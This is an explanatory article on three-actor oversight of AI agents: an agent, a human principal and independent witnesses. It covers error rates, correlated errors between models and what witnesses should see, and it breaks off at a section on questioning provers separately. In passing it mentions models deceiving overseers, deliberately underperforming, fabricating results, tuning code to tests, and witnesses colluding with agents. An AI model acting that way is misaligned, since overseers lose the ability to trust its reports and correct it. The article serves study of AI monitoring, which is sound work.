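# Overseeing AI agents with three actors: the agent, the human principal and independent witnesses

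## What are the three roles, and why add a third actor?

An AI agent is a software system, usually built on a language model, that plans and carries out tasks with tools such as a browser, a database or a payment service. People who give work to an agent need a way to find out whether it did the work properly. The simplest arrangement has two parties, the agent and the person it works for. A three-actor design adds a witness, whose job is to tell that person what the agent actually said or did. The witness may be another model, an ordinary program, an outside service or a human.

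A company that buys parts from a few hundred suppliers might use an AI agent to match invoices to orders and propose payments. A finance officer is responsible for the money that leaves the account, and can release a payment, refuse it or switch the agent off. A witness compares each proposed payment with the supplier's delivery record, which warehouse staff sign as they unload the truck. If the agent proposes to pay for 400 valves and the record shows 340, the witness reports the gap but does not correct the amount or cancel the payment. The officer reads the report, perhaps calls the supplier, and decides what to do about the payment.

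The officer is the principal, the human the agent acts for. The three roles differ in what each party knows (or, for software, can read), what it may do and what it is responsible for.

| | Agent | Principal | Witness |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the example | AI system that proposes payments | Finance officer | Program that checks delivery records |
| Knows | The invoices, the orders and its own working | The company's aims, the proposal, and what the other two report | The proposal, and a delivery record that the agent did not write |
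| May do | Propose, or act within limits that the principal sets | Accept, refuse, stop the work, change the limits | Report |
| Answers for | Nothing in law; a human owner answers for it | The outcome | The accuracy of its report |

The agent's entry in the last row follows from the law of agency. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) gives the common-law definition of agency, in which one person acts on another's behalf and under that person's control. The American restatement of that law limits the roles of agent and principal to people and bodies with legal capacity, so software is an agent only by analogy. Some designs therefore name the responsible people in the request. In *Authority-Inference Separation in Agentic Finance* (2026), every financial action that an AI proposes includes the names of a human owner and the body that approved its mandate. A witness that is a program needs a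 human owner for the same reason.

### Reporting and deciding

A witness reports its findings to the principal, who decides what to do. The closest published match to the three roles comes from software engineering, where Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, separate an AI that writes a program, an AI that gathers evidence about it, and a human who decides whether to release it. The witness may demonstrate a defect but may not repair it, because repairing it would make the witness a second builder with a builder's incentives. Its report lists what it verified, what failed and what it could not check. Sion and April leave out any overall trust score because nobody has an empirical basis for reducing such mixed evidence to one number.

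Their experiment also suggests why a report should not turn into a decision automatically. A coding agent wrote three small services, five times each, and all fifteen programs were correct. When the researchers let the witness's tests act as a gate, with any failed test blocking release, the gate blocked fourteen of the fifteen. Much of this was the researchers' own fault, as their test software ran some of the tests wrongly. With that repaired, the gate still blocked eight, and the number fell to two only once they had set aside every invalid test. A human who can read which tests the builder disputes, and why, can sort out such cases fairly quickly. A bare "block" gives that human nothing to work with. (How many faulty programs the gate would have caught is unknown, as there were none to catch.)

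*Separating Automation Gains from Agent Contributions in AI-Assisted Model Validation* (2026) sets the same limit on AI systems that help check models others have developed. These systems may write proposed claims, requests and tests, but they may not assign severity ratings, give approvals or close cases. If the system fails to save a result, the item stays pending, so a crash is not treated as approval.

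A report is of little use to a principal who cannot or will not act on it. As Kolt observes, monitoring identifies problems but does not by itself prevent or punish them.

The same party can hold different roles in different designs. *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985) lists real three-tier cases, including manager-foreman-worker and shareholder-manager-worker. The manager is the principal in the first and has the witness's role in the second. Similarly, the finance officer is the AI's principal but the company owners' agent. The terms also differ between papers. Tirole's "supervisor" is the witness, whereas *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) uses "supervisor agent" for the principal, which in that paper may itself be a language model handing out subtasks.

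### Where the design comes from

The three-actor design draws mainly on the economics of principal, supervisor and agent, research on AI debate, and the separation of duties in accounting and computer security, and has no single founding text. In Tirole's paper, which belongs to the economics, the middle tier exists only to obtain information that the top tier lacks. AI debate, in which two AIs argue opposite answers before a judge, supplies the idea of a witness who argues against the agent. *Coupled Control, Structured Memory, and Verifiable Action in Agentic AI* (2026), which compares AI systems with the behavior of squirrels, lists debate among the antecedents of systems that divide proposing, executing, checking and attacking among different parties. It treats the benefit of such a division, rightly it seems, as a conjecture to be judged only by whether benchmark results show fewer shared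 errors or fewer silent failures.

Separation of duties is the oldest of these ideas in practice. A clerk who can order goods, confirm their arrival and pay for them can pay for goods that never came, so accountants divide the work among several people. David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst and Whinney applied the principle to computer security in a paper comparing military and commercial policy. *Commercial Security*, a University of Cambridge page on their work, summarizes their core argument that most businesses need their data to be accurate more than secret, and that a company can check a stock list by counting the stock. NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems* records an October 1987 meeting that two computing societies and two US government bodies sponsored in response to the paper. The principle is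 still standard. *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), the US Government Accountability Office's rulebook for federal agencies, lists segregation of duties among its control activities.

Designers of AI systems have recently adopted separation of duties almost unchanged. *ContextNest* (2026) governs the documents that AI agents read, and in its stricter mode even senior reviewers cannot approve versions they wrote themselves. *L3M* (2026), a runtime for AI agents, offers a pattern in which one agent can build a program but not run it, and another can run it but not alter it.

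But separation of duties divides power, which does not by itself produce information. If the AI drafts payments and the officer releases them, the company has already separated two duties. The officer can still follow the rule by releasing every payment the AI drafts, without learning anything about the valves. The delivery check gives the officer information that could justify refusing a payment.

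### The trouble with two actors

Information asymmetry means that one party in a relationship has better or different information than the other. Kolt finds it both before and after a user delegates a task. Beforehand, the user can hardly tell whether a general-purpose assistant can do a specialized job. Afterwards, the user may be unable to tell whether it did the job well. Economists call the first problem adverse selection (hidden information about what the agent is like) and the second moral hazard (hidden action once it has the job). The finance officer faces both problems. They can hardly tell whether the AI handles partial deliveries correctly, and they may be unable to tell whether it looked up the order for these valves instead of filling in a likely figure.

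Rauba and colleagues explain why the principal can't easily close the gap by observing the agent. The agent has read material that the principal never sees. Its internal computations are hard to interpret, and its explanations may be reconstructions that don't match how it reached its answer. Monitoring also stops being practical if checking takes longer than the task itself. They estimate that at the start of 2026, models could complete tasks on their own that would take a human about five hours, up from about 30 minutes a year earlier. An officer who redid every such task by hand would have no reason to use an agent.

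Often the only remaining account is the agent's own. The officer sees the line "400 valves, matched to order" because the AI wrote it.

The economics assumes an agent with interests of its own, and researchers disagree about whether AI agents have any. Rauba and colleagues take conflicting goals seriously because models have deceived their overseers in experiments. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, think that most present-day agents arguably have no hidden agenda, though they acknowledge laboratory cases in which models deliberately underperformed. Kolt argues that the problem with AI agents is often competence, whereas with human agents it is motivation. This dispute matters less for deciding whether to have a witness than for deciding what to do about an error. The officer cannot tell an invoice that the AI misread from one that it padded, and the delivery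 record exposes both. But the remedy depends on the cause, since a bonus or penalty does nothing for an agent that cannot do the job.

### What a witness adds and what it costs

The most obvious benefit of adding a witness is a second source of evidence. A corroborator is a witness that checks the agent's claims against material the agent did not write, as in the delivery check. *Artificial Organisations* (2026) describes a system for composing documents that pairs a corroborator with a critic. The corroborator has the source materials and looks for invented claims. The critic gets only the draft and the assignment, and judges whether the argument is coherent. A critic of the payment proposals would not discover that sixty valves were missing, but it might well ask why the same supplier billed twice in one week. When an error is in the reasoning and there is no outside record to check, a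 witness can also argue against the agent's answer.

In Sion and April's framework, the witnesses' reports also record what the human knew when authorizing a release. If signed, this record can serve as proof to outsiders.

A witness can also deter careless work. In Tirole's example, a production engineer samples a worker's pieces, counts the faulty ones and reports the number. If pay falls as the count rises, the worker has reason to take more care over every piece, including those nobody will inspect. It is doubtful how far this applies to AI. Money and reputation do not obviously motivate software, as Kolt points out, and designing it to value them would create the same conflicts of interest that agency law tries to manage. A witness can deter an AI agent only if the witness's reports change how the agent is trained or deployed, and the agent's behavior changes in response.

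The third actor also costs money. Tirole assumes in his model that an honest witness costs no more than its information is worth, and a company should ask whether that holds before it installs one. In Sion and April's study, independent checking used between 67,000 and 126,000 tokens (the word fragments by which providers bill) for each program, on top of the cost of writing it. *Separating Automation Gains from Agent Contributions in AI-Assisted Model Validation* caps its demonstration task at 300 seconds, 16 tool calls and five dollars a run. These sums are modest for one run but add up for a company that pays thousands of invoices a month.

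False alarms are a greater burden than computing. Each one delays a supplier who did deliver and takes up some of the officer's attention. Tomašev and colleagues use span of control, a concept from management research, to ask how many AI agents one person can oversee without fatigue and with an acceptable error rate. One person can oversee fewer agents if a witness flags too much.

The principal also has to trust the witness. An AI witness has the weaknesses of other AI systems, and Kolt warns that if its presence makes people rely more heavily on agents, its failure will do wider damage. A witness may also have reasons to slant its report. In Tirole's simplest case, a supervisor who can trade favors with the worker out of the principal's sight becomes useless. These risks are reasons to focus scrutiny where mistakes would do the most harm. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026)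 recommends the principal's explicit approval before an agent commits to irreversible or high-value transactions. A transfer to a new overseas supplier would need approval, but a monthly bill for cleaning supplies probably would not.

### Voting, chains of command and self-review

A vote among several models differs from oversight by witnesses. In a vote, every model answers the same question, a counting rule settles the result, and no model reports on another's conduct. If five models see only an invoice for 400 valves, they may agree unanimously to pay it even though sixty of the valves never arrived. One program with access to the delivery record would do better, because it could compare the invoice with what was delivered.

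In a chain of command, authority passes downward. Tomašev and colleagues describe chains in which one agent delegates to a second and the second to a third. They worry that each will carry out any instruction that breaks no hard rule, so that a small misunderstanding at the top travels all the way down. A witness stands outside the chain. It gives the agent no orders and should take none from it. Sion and April require that the agent's software must not start, configure or shut down the witness. Tirole's three tiers are a borderline case because in some of his examples the middle party also pays the bottom one, as a contractor pays a subcontractor, and so is partly its boss.

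Self-review takes the least extra effort of the alternatives, but it fails in less obvious ways. An agent that tests its own program may tune the program to the tests. It may also misread the specification and repeat the misreading in its tests, so that a wrong program passes. In their experiment, Sion and April found that the agent left some behaviour untested, but they observed neither of these other failures. They planted 46 faults in reference versions of the three services and checked which sets of tests caught them. The coding agent's own tests caught 85.1 percent on average. A witness running on the same model, but in a fresh session without the agent's conversation, caught 95.4 percent. The two did equally well on 34 of the faults; the witness did better on eleven and the agent on one. In one service, two faults tied a security-relevant key or a page marker to a login session instead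 of to the user. The agent had written that part correctly every time but never tested it, so its tests missed both faults in all five runs. The witness caught them six times out of ten.

The advantage varied across the three services, and on one there was none: both sets of tests caught the same fourteen of fifteen faults. A witness from a different AI company did no better overall than the agent's own tests, but the experiment used only one pair of models, so the effect of a different maker cannot be separated from that of a weaker tester.

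## How much does an independent witness's agreement prove?

Even the better witness in Sion and April's experiment missed about one planted fault in twenty, so a report of "no fault found" still leaves some chance of a fault. That chance depends on how often the agent errs, how often the witness misses a fault and how often it raises a false alarm. With two witnesses, it also depends on how often both miss the same fault, which is usually the hardest of these rates to measure.

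### What one pass is worth

Suppose that 10% of the payments the AI agent proposes are faulty, and that the witness misses 20% of the faulty ones and flags 5% of the sound ones. Out of 10,000 payments, 1,000 are faulty, and the witness passes 200 of them. It also passes 8,550 of the 9,000 sound ones. The finance officer therefore receives 8,750 payments marked "no fault found", of which 200, or 2.3%, are faulty.

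This is an application of Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence:

P(fault | pass) = (0.10 × 0.20) / (0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90 × 0.95) = 0.023

Odds are easier to work with when there are several witnesses. The odds of a fault start at 1 to 9. A pass multiplies them by the miss rate divided by the share of sound payments that pass, or 0.20 / 0.95, which is about 0.21. If a witness passes every payment, the ratio is 1 and a pass doesn't change the odds.

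The ratio describes the witness, but the share of passed payments that are faulty also depends on how often the agent proposes faulty ones. If half of the proposed payments were faulty, 17% of those the witness passed would still be faulty. So an officer who knows only that the witness catches 80% of faults can't tell how far to trust a payment it has passed. The witness also flags 450 sound payments along with 800 faulty ones, so over a third of its flags are false alarms.

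### Adding a second witness

If a second witness has the same error rates and errs independently, a second pass multiplies the odds of a fault by 0.21 again, and only 0.5% of the payments that pass both are faulty. The witnesses err independently if, among faulty payments, a miss by one doesn't change the probability that the other missed too, and the same holds for false alarms among sound payments. Two accurate witnesses agree most of the time because both are usually right, so frequent agreement doesn't show that their errors are related.

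At the other extreme, the second witness is the same program reading the same records. It repeats every verdict, so 2.3% of the passed payments are still faulty.

Most real pairs fall in between. Suppose both witnesses compare invoices with delivery records. Some faulty invoices bill for the right number of valves but give a fraudster's bank account. Delivery records contain no account numbers, so neither witness can catch these invoices. This is a shared blind spot, a class of faults that several witnesses fail to see for the same reason.

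Suppose neither witness can see 10% of all faults, and each still misses 20% overall. Each must then miss one in nine of the visible faults, since 0.10 + 0.90 × 1/9 = 0.20. If the witnesses miss visible faults independently, both miss 0.10 + 0.90 × (1/9)², or 11.1%, of all faults. Of the payments that both witnesses pass, 1.3% are faulty.

| Witnesses | Faulty payments that pass, of 1,000 | Sound payments held up, of 9,000 | Faulty share of what passes |
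|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 0 | 10% |
| One | 200 | 450 | 2.3% |
| Two identical | 200 | 450 | 2.3% |
| Two with a shared blind spot | 111 | 878 | 1.3% |
| Two independent | 40 | 878 | 0.5% |

A third witness with the same blind spot would reduce the number of missed faults from 111 to 101, and adding more such witnesses would never bring it below 100.

The third column shows that adding a second witness delays more sound payments. If a payment needs a pass from both witnesses, and their false alarms are independent, then 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%, of sound payments wait for the officer's attention. The company could instead hold a payment only when both witnesses flag it. That would delay just 0.25% of sound payments, but two independent witnesses would then let 36% of faults through, which is more than a single witness would miss.

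### When unanimity is a bad sign

If the same problem can affect all the witnesses, unanimous agreement may be weaker evidence than near-unanimous agreement. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) models this for police line-ups, where eyewitnesses try to pick a culprit from a row of people. In the model, an eyewitness normally picks a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time. But in 1% of line-ups the procedure is biased (perhaps because only the suspect fits the description), and eyewitnesses pick the suspect 90% of the time, guilty or not. Starting from even odds, the probability of guilt peaks at about 94% after three unanimous identifications and falls with further ones. Even if only one line-up in 10,000 is biased, ten unanimous identifications are weaker evidence of guilt than three.

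Eyewitnesses often fail to recognize a guilty person in a fair line-up, so a long unbroken run of identifications is unlikely, whereas a biased line-up easily produces one.

Gunn and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the Sanhedrin, an ancient Jewish court whose 23 judges had to acquit a defendant if all of them voted to condemn. They assume that a judge votes against 75% of guilty defendants and 14% of innocent ones, and that in 1% of trials some bias raises both figures to 95%. If half of all defendants are guilty, the probability of guilt is 99% when 20 judges vote to condemn, 79% when 22 do, and 59% when all 23 do. The exact figures mean little, because the 95% is an arbitrary choice and real judges talk to each other. But the fall in probability near unanimity requires only a rare failure that makes judges agree more reliably than a defendant's guilt does.

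The payment example can show the same effect. A payment to a fraudster's account always passes the delivery check, whereas a sound payment has a 5% chance of a false alarm each time. Each further pass therefore makes fraud slightly more likely relative to a sound payment. The share of faulty payments among those that pass every time is lowest after three passes, at 1.3%, and rises to 3.0% by twenty, higher than after one. (If fraudulent payments set off chance alarms as often as sound ones do, the share would level off instead of rising.) With two or three witnesses, this reversal hardly matters. Extra agreement soon stops adding much evidence, which is a more practical concern.

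### How alike are language models' errors?

Two studies from 2025 measured how often AI models make the same mistakes, mainly with multiple-choice questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 349 models on one public leaderboard and 71 on another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the smaller leaderboard (33% would be expected by chance) and 42% of the time on the larger one (13% by chance). Some of this overlap may come from the questions, because a plausible wrong option attracts most of those who err. But some pairs agreed too often for this to be the whole explanation. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two.

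They also found that more accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend among 130 models. Their measure compares two models' rate of agreement with the rate expected from two unrelated models of the same accuracy. It is 0 when the two rates are equal and 1 when the models always agree.

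Goel and colleagues had nine models grade the written answers of 39 others without an answer key. The graders favored models that resembled themselves, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. One grader, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of the answers from a small model in its own family as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice version of the questions, the small model had scored 41% and Llama 51%. A witness with this tendency approves errors it would have made itself.

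Results from 2026 put numbers on what this similarity costs. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The study converts the average correlation between the models' errors, r, into an equivalent number of independent votes:

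effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With nine models and an average correlation of 0.39, the panel was worth about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more models at that correlation would never raise this above about 2.6. All nine models gave the same answer on 319 of 1,000 items, and 9.1% of those answers were wrong. If the models' errors had been independent, only about 0.02% would have been wrong. Unanimous answers were still more reliable than split ones, since the majority was right on only 63% of the items where the models disagreed.

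Even on items where at least 80% of the people had agreed, the nine models together counted for only as much as 2.7 independent votes, so reasonable readings of ambiguous items don't fully explain the models' shared errors. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

It's less clear whether such a panel is worth having. In Kohli's tests, the best single model roughly matched or beat the panel. *SynthAVE* (2026), which uses AI judges to check product data for online shops, reports a similar figure of 2.6 effective votes from 21 judge configurations, but its panel beat every individual judge.

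The latest study, from November 2026, examines pairs, which are closer to a three-actor design. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had 15 models judge the same true and false claims, and counted how often two of them accepted the same false one. If the models miss shares p₁ and p₂ of the false claims, and their misses have correlation ρ, then

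share missed by both = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

The two payment witnesses with the shared blind spot have a correlation of about 0.44 on faulty payments, so the probability that both miss a faulty payment is 0.04 + 0.44 × 0.16 = 0.11, as before. By this formula, making the witnesses less alike or more accurate reduces shared misses.

Gorbett and colleagues also report what share of the better reader's errors the other reader exposes by disagreeing. The share averaged between 39% and 43% when they used simple classifiers, called probes, to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. In the payment example, the share is 80% for the independent pair and 44% for the pair with the blind spot, so the invented blind spot is about as bad as what they measured. A witness reviewing an agent's own work might do worse, because the models in this study judged claims that neither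 had written.

A company that wants to measure its own witnesses' shared errors rarely knows which of the passed payments were faulty. Gorbett and colleagues offer a partial solution, which is to ask both witnesses whether a delivery was complete and, separately, whether it was incomplete. If both say yes to both questions, they share an error, and the company can tell without counting the valves. The test misses shared errors when both witnesses consistently give the same wrong answer. After the researchers corrected for the models' tendency to say yes, the test caught between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in written answers, depending on the dataset.

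With three or more witnesses, a company also needs to know how often they all miss the same fault. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) shows that pairwise correlations don't determine how often all models fail at once, and that this rate limits the gain from combining them. If three payment witnesses each miss 20% of faults, and any two of them both miss 11.1%, all three might miss anything from 2.2% to 11.1%. On a set of mathematics problems, 17 models all failed on 5.2% of the items. On the 130 graduate-level science questions that 52 models all answered, at least one model was right every time. The rate of shared failure evidently depends on the task, so a company has to measure it on its own work.

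### Ways to separate the errors

The easiest remedy, taking the witness from another AI company, helps only a little. In the study by Gorbett and colleagues, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of probe, that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. In Kohli's panel, each of the three most similar pairs combined models from different companies, and Claude and Gemini were the most similar. *SynthAVE* is more favorable to mixing families, with a correlation of 0.53 within families and 0.34 across them. Individual pairs vary far more than these averages. In the data of Gorbett and colleagues, the share of false claims that both models accepted ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so testing a particular pair on known faults is a better guide than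 knowing which companies made the models.

A witness that works differently from the agent may still make the same errors. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared two "decision models", which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no reasoning, with three language models on grading essays, chemistry answers and chatbot replies. The language models repeated 96% of the most confident errors made by Jev, one of the decision models, compared with about 50% expected if the errors were independent. For the other decision model, Perplexity's Decider, the figures were 87% and 48%. Passing a decision model's doubtful cases to a language model improved on the best single judge by at most 2.7 percentage points.

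Some of these may not be errors in the ordinary sense. On most of the rating tasks, Jev and the language models gave lower marks than the human raters, perhaps because the humans followed unwritten conventions. The Decider is also a retrained language model, so it differs less from the others than its output suggests. Still, anyone who hopes a new design will make its errors independent should test for that first.

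In all of these studies, the models read the same material, so the results can't show how much a second source of evidence would help. The payment example suggests it could help a lot. Suppose the company adds a simple program that compares the account number on each invoice with a register of suppliers' accounts. The program catches every payment to a fraudster's account and nothing else, so it misses 90% of faults. Yet the program and one delivery check together let only 100 of the 1,000 faults through, while two delivery checks let 111 through, although each catches 80% on its own. The program also raises no false alarms, as long as the register is up to date.

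This works only if the evidence really is separate. If the AI agent updates the register from incoming invoices, the fraudster's account appears in both places and the comparison finds nothing wrong. (Restricting what a witness sees of the agent's work can also help to keep their errors apart.)

Another option is to replace some of the judgment with logic. *FORMALJUDGE* (Zhou, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses a language model to turn an instruction into rules and a solver, a program that tests logical conditions mechanically, to apply them. In the paper's example, a user wants a trip to Paris for at most $800, with the hotel starting on the day of arrival. The agent books a flight that lands on March 16 and a hotel from March 15, for a total of $750. The language model splits the request into small facts to check, such as the total cost and the two dates. Ordinary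 code reads what it can from the booking data, and the model answers simple questions about the rest. The model then writes the rules in Dafny, a programming language that lets a computer prove whether they hold. The trip meets the budget rule but fails because the hotel date breaks the arrival rule. A model judging the whole trip at once might overlook the one-day gap.

Zhou and colleagues report that FormalJudge improved on ordinary AI judges by an average of 16.6%, on work by agents built on seven different models. The gain was about 9 percentage points on errands such as ordering food and booking travel, 16 on unsafe actions and 28 on agents that had made up their results. Part of the gain came from running code at all, since a judge that wrote ordinary Python checks gained about 4 points on the errands. In a separate test, a small judge model using FormalJudge detected deception by agents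 ten times its size with over 90% accuracy.

In the main comparison, however, the "correct" verdicts came from a majority vote of three leading models, one of which also served as the judge. If all three make the same mistake, the experiment counts it as the correct verdict.

The method's weakest point is translation. Zhou and colleagues trace most of the remaining errors to the language model, which sometimes splits the instruction into the wrong rules or misreads the facts. For example, a finance officer might ask the agent to pay only for goods that have arrived. If the model turns this into "a delivery record exists for the order", the solver will correctly prove that a payment for 400 valves obeys the rule, even though only 340 arrived. If the agent misreads the instruction in the same way, the two share a blind spot again. An officer could reasonably check the translation once by hand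 for a rule that applies to thousands of payments, but this is much harder when every task brings new rules.

### When a second opinion is worth paying for

In the payment example, a second witness checks the 8,750 payments that the first one passed. It catches another 160 faults if the two are independent and another 89 if they share the blind spot. Either way, it also holds about 430 more sound payments. Suppose each held payment costs $20 of the officer's time, the officer always settles it correctly, and the witness costs almost nothing to run. The independent witness then pays for itself if the average faulty payment would lose the company more than about $73. The threshold is $116 with the shared blind spot and $20 for the account-number program. An identical witness would pass the same payments again, so it isn't worth adding even if it's free.

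This calculation takes the agent's error rate as fixed. *Clause for Concern*, by Garbuz, Procaccia and colleagues, covers the case where checking also changes how well the agent works. A customer pays an AI provider for a task but can't see whether the provider used its best model or a cheap one. The customer gets a rough signal for free, such as whether a piece of code compiles, and may then pay an expert to review the work. The contract states in advance which signals lead to a review and what the provider earns for each result. Money can work as an incentive because the party being paid is a company. The paper does not model the reviewer's own motives.

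In one of their examples, a good model costs the provider 1 to run and produces work worth 2 to the customer, while a bad model costs nothing and produces nothing of value. The free signal looks the same for both, and a review that reveals which model did the work costs 1. The provider has no reason to use the good model unless the work is reviewed. But the customer then pays 1 to the provider and 1 to the reviewer for work worth 2, so the cost of the review cancels the whole benefit of delegating.

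Checking is more likely to be worth its cost if the free signal is related to quality, because the customer can then review selectively. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by the same five researchers, tested this on data from a question-answering benchmark. The free signal was whether an answer was longer than 250 characters, and the paid review was a human comparison with a reference answer. Under the best contract, the customer reviewed only the short answers and paid $0.47 for each one that the reviewer preferred to the reference. Long answers earned $0.03 each without review. If a preferred answer is worth $2 to the customer, the customer gained an average of $1.00 per answer, 14% more than under the best contract without selective review.

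Which cases are best to review also depends on the price. In a second experiment, on software repairs, the customer got the results of two tests for free and could pay for eight more. When testing was cheap, the best policy was to run the extra tests on work that had passed both free tests. As the price rose, it became better to use them to give a second chance to work that had failed both, and eventually to run no extra tests.

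Random spot checks can also save money. In theory, a customer could cut the cost of checking almost to zero by checking more and more rarely while promising ever larger payments for work that passes. But Saig and colleagues note that no real customer could afford those payments, and that any risk-averse provider would refuse the gamble. They therefore consider customers who cannot commit to a checking rate in advance, and contracts in which a check can only lower the payment. Spot checks can still be cheaper than a fixed rule under either restriction, but the maximum saving is an open question.

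## What should each actor be allowed to see?

A company that has decided which payments to check still has to decide what the witness may read. Suppose the AI agent proposes to pay for 400 valves, and its reasoning includes the line "340 on the first truck, but this supplier usually sends the rest within a day". A witness that reads this may find it sensible and approve the payment, while one that sees only the amount and the supplier's name has no basis for an opinion. The company can show the witness the agent's reasoning, a log of its actions, the finished result or the original records, and these have different effects.

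### The agent's reasoning

*How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (Tu, Ni and Bi, 2026) tested how a witness's verdict changes when it reads the reasoning behind an answer. A small model, Qwen3-8B, answered 500 factual questions and got 23% of them right. Ten models judged the answers without an answer key, once from the answer alone and once with the reasoning included. Here are the results for four judges, converted into misses (the share of wrong answers accepted) and false alarms (the share of right answers rejected).

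| Judge | Misses, answer only | Misses, with reasoning | False alarms, answer only | False alarms, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% | 86% | 16% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 30% | 29% | 11% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% | 23% | 9% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% | 8% | 9% | 44% |

The weakest judge in the table took on the mistakes it was supposed to find. In 34% of all cases, Qwen3-8B rejected a wrong answer at first and accepted it after reading the reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.5 used the same reasoning to find errors, but it also became suspicious of many right answers. Its overall accuracy rose from 76% to 84% only because most of the answers were wrong. If the agent were usually right, that many false alarms would outweigh the extra errors caught. (The pattern depends on the task. On school mathematics problems, Claude's false alarms fell slightly when it read the reasoning.)

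Strong judges were also swayed by reasoning. When DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote the answers, every judge accepted more of them after reading its reasoning, which was more polished than the small model's.

Judges respond partly to how smoothly the reasoning reads. In another test, Tu and colleagues inserted four true but irrelevant statements, such as how long the Earth takes to orbit the Sun, at the start of the reasoning. The answers stayed the same, but the share that GPT-4o accepted fell from 49% to 18%. All of these judges had to give a verdict without reasoning first, and today's models are stronger, so the exact rates are probably out of date.

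The same study suggests that having a separate copy of a model judge its answers doesn't help if the copy also reads the reasoning. Qwen3-8B accepted 61.4% of its own answers when it judged them in the conversation that produced them. A separate copy that read the reasoning accepted 61.7%, and a copy that saw only the answers accepted 53.7%.

### Starting a fresh session

The easiest way to withhold the reasoning is to open a new session and paste in only the finished work. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested this on 30 pieces of code, documentation and presentation scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had written, each with five planted errors. The same model then reviewed them in four ways. The F1 scores below combine the share of planted errors the reviewer found with the share of its findings that were real.

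| Review | F1 |
|---|---|
| Fresh session, finished work only | 28.6% |
| Original session, first review | 27.1% |
| Fresh session, finished work and original instructions | 23.8% |
| Original session, second review | 21.7% |

Only the difference between the top and bottom rows is statistically reliable. A company that wants a second review should therefore hold it in a new session, but the experiment doesn't show that a fresh review beats a single self-review. Song claimed that it did in the paper's first version, but withdrew the claim after finding that it rested on one of three runs. Song also left out another run because its records might not have been genuine model output. Language complicates the remaining result, because the fresh sessions wrote their reviews in English and the original sessions wrote theirs in Korean.

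Song's reviewers, who had only the text, found fewer than 30% of the planted errors in every condition. Sion and April's fresh-session witness did far better, but it wrote tests for programs, and running a program produces evidence beyond its text.

*VETR* (Ma, Ai and colleagues, 2026) reports a clearer benefit from limiting the witness's memory, in a system that edits three-dimensional scenes. The agent is a model that writes a program to change the scene, and the witness is a model that compares the resulting image with a target picture. The witness normally starts each comparison with an empty memory. When the researchers made the two models share a memory, two measures of the difference between the final image and the target rose by 12.7% and 23.7%. Shortening the agent's history of its own attempts did more harm, raising the same measures by 48.5% and 79.0%.

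Some designs show the reviewer the purpose of the work but not the conversation. *COWRITER* (Amar, Lieber and colleagues, 2026) describes a writing assistant whose reviewer reads the draft and the author's stated goal and can look up sources, but can't see the chat. The paper compares it with an ordinary assistant that also lacked several other features, so the results don't show what effect hiding the chat had.

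### When the witness sees too little

Withholding material can also ruin a check. In *Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?*, Sheshanarayana and Goli (2026) started with about 2,200 test cases built from records of AI agents at work. Seven models judged the cases from the full record. For each correct verdict, the researchers then hid part of the record and asked the model again.

Replacing a series of steps with a single summary action undid 31.0% of the correct verdicts. Hiding work that the agent had delegated to another agent undid 30.9%, and removing the earlier history undid 20.3%. The agent had done the same work in each case. Restoring the missing material made 85.5% of the lost verdicts correct again, but 5.2% of the verdicts that had stayed correct became wrong.

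A lost verdict could be either a wrong answer or no usable answer. Witnesses that judged directly tended to give wrong answers, whereas those that first had to list their evidence tended to abstain. On one set of tasks, summarizing the steps made Gemini 3.7 Flash lose 18% of its correct verdicts when it judged directly and 33% when it had to cite evidence. The finance officer might still prefer the witness that cites evidence, because "I can't tell whether the valves arrived" prompts a call to the warehouse and a mistaken pass doesn't.

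These results are compatible with the harm that Tu and colleagues found, because the two studies withheld different things. Tu and colleagues hid the agent's argument for its answer, while Sheshanarayana and Goli mainly hid which tools the agent used and what the tools returned. An agent can argue persuasively for paying for 400 valves, but it can't change the warehouse database's recorded reply if other software keeps the log.

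For the payment check, this suggests giving the witness the proposal, the delivery record and the log of the agent's lookups, but not the agent's commentary. If the witness is a strong model, the company could let it read the agent's reasoning after it records a first verdict. The officer would then see whether the reasoning changed the verdict, and in which direction.

### Questioning two provers separately

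Separation also has a basis in mathematics. When police suspect two people of inventing an alibi, they question each one in a separate room. The pair may have rehearsed for weeks, but neither knows what the other is being asked. If one says they took a taxi home and the other says they walked, the detective can reject their story without knowing how they really got home.

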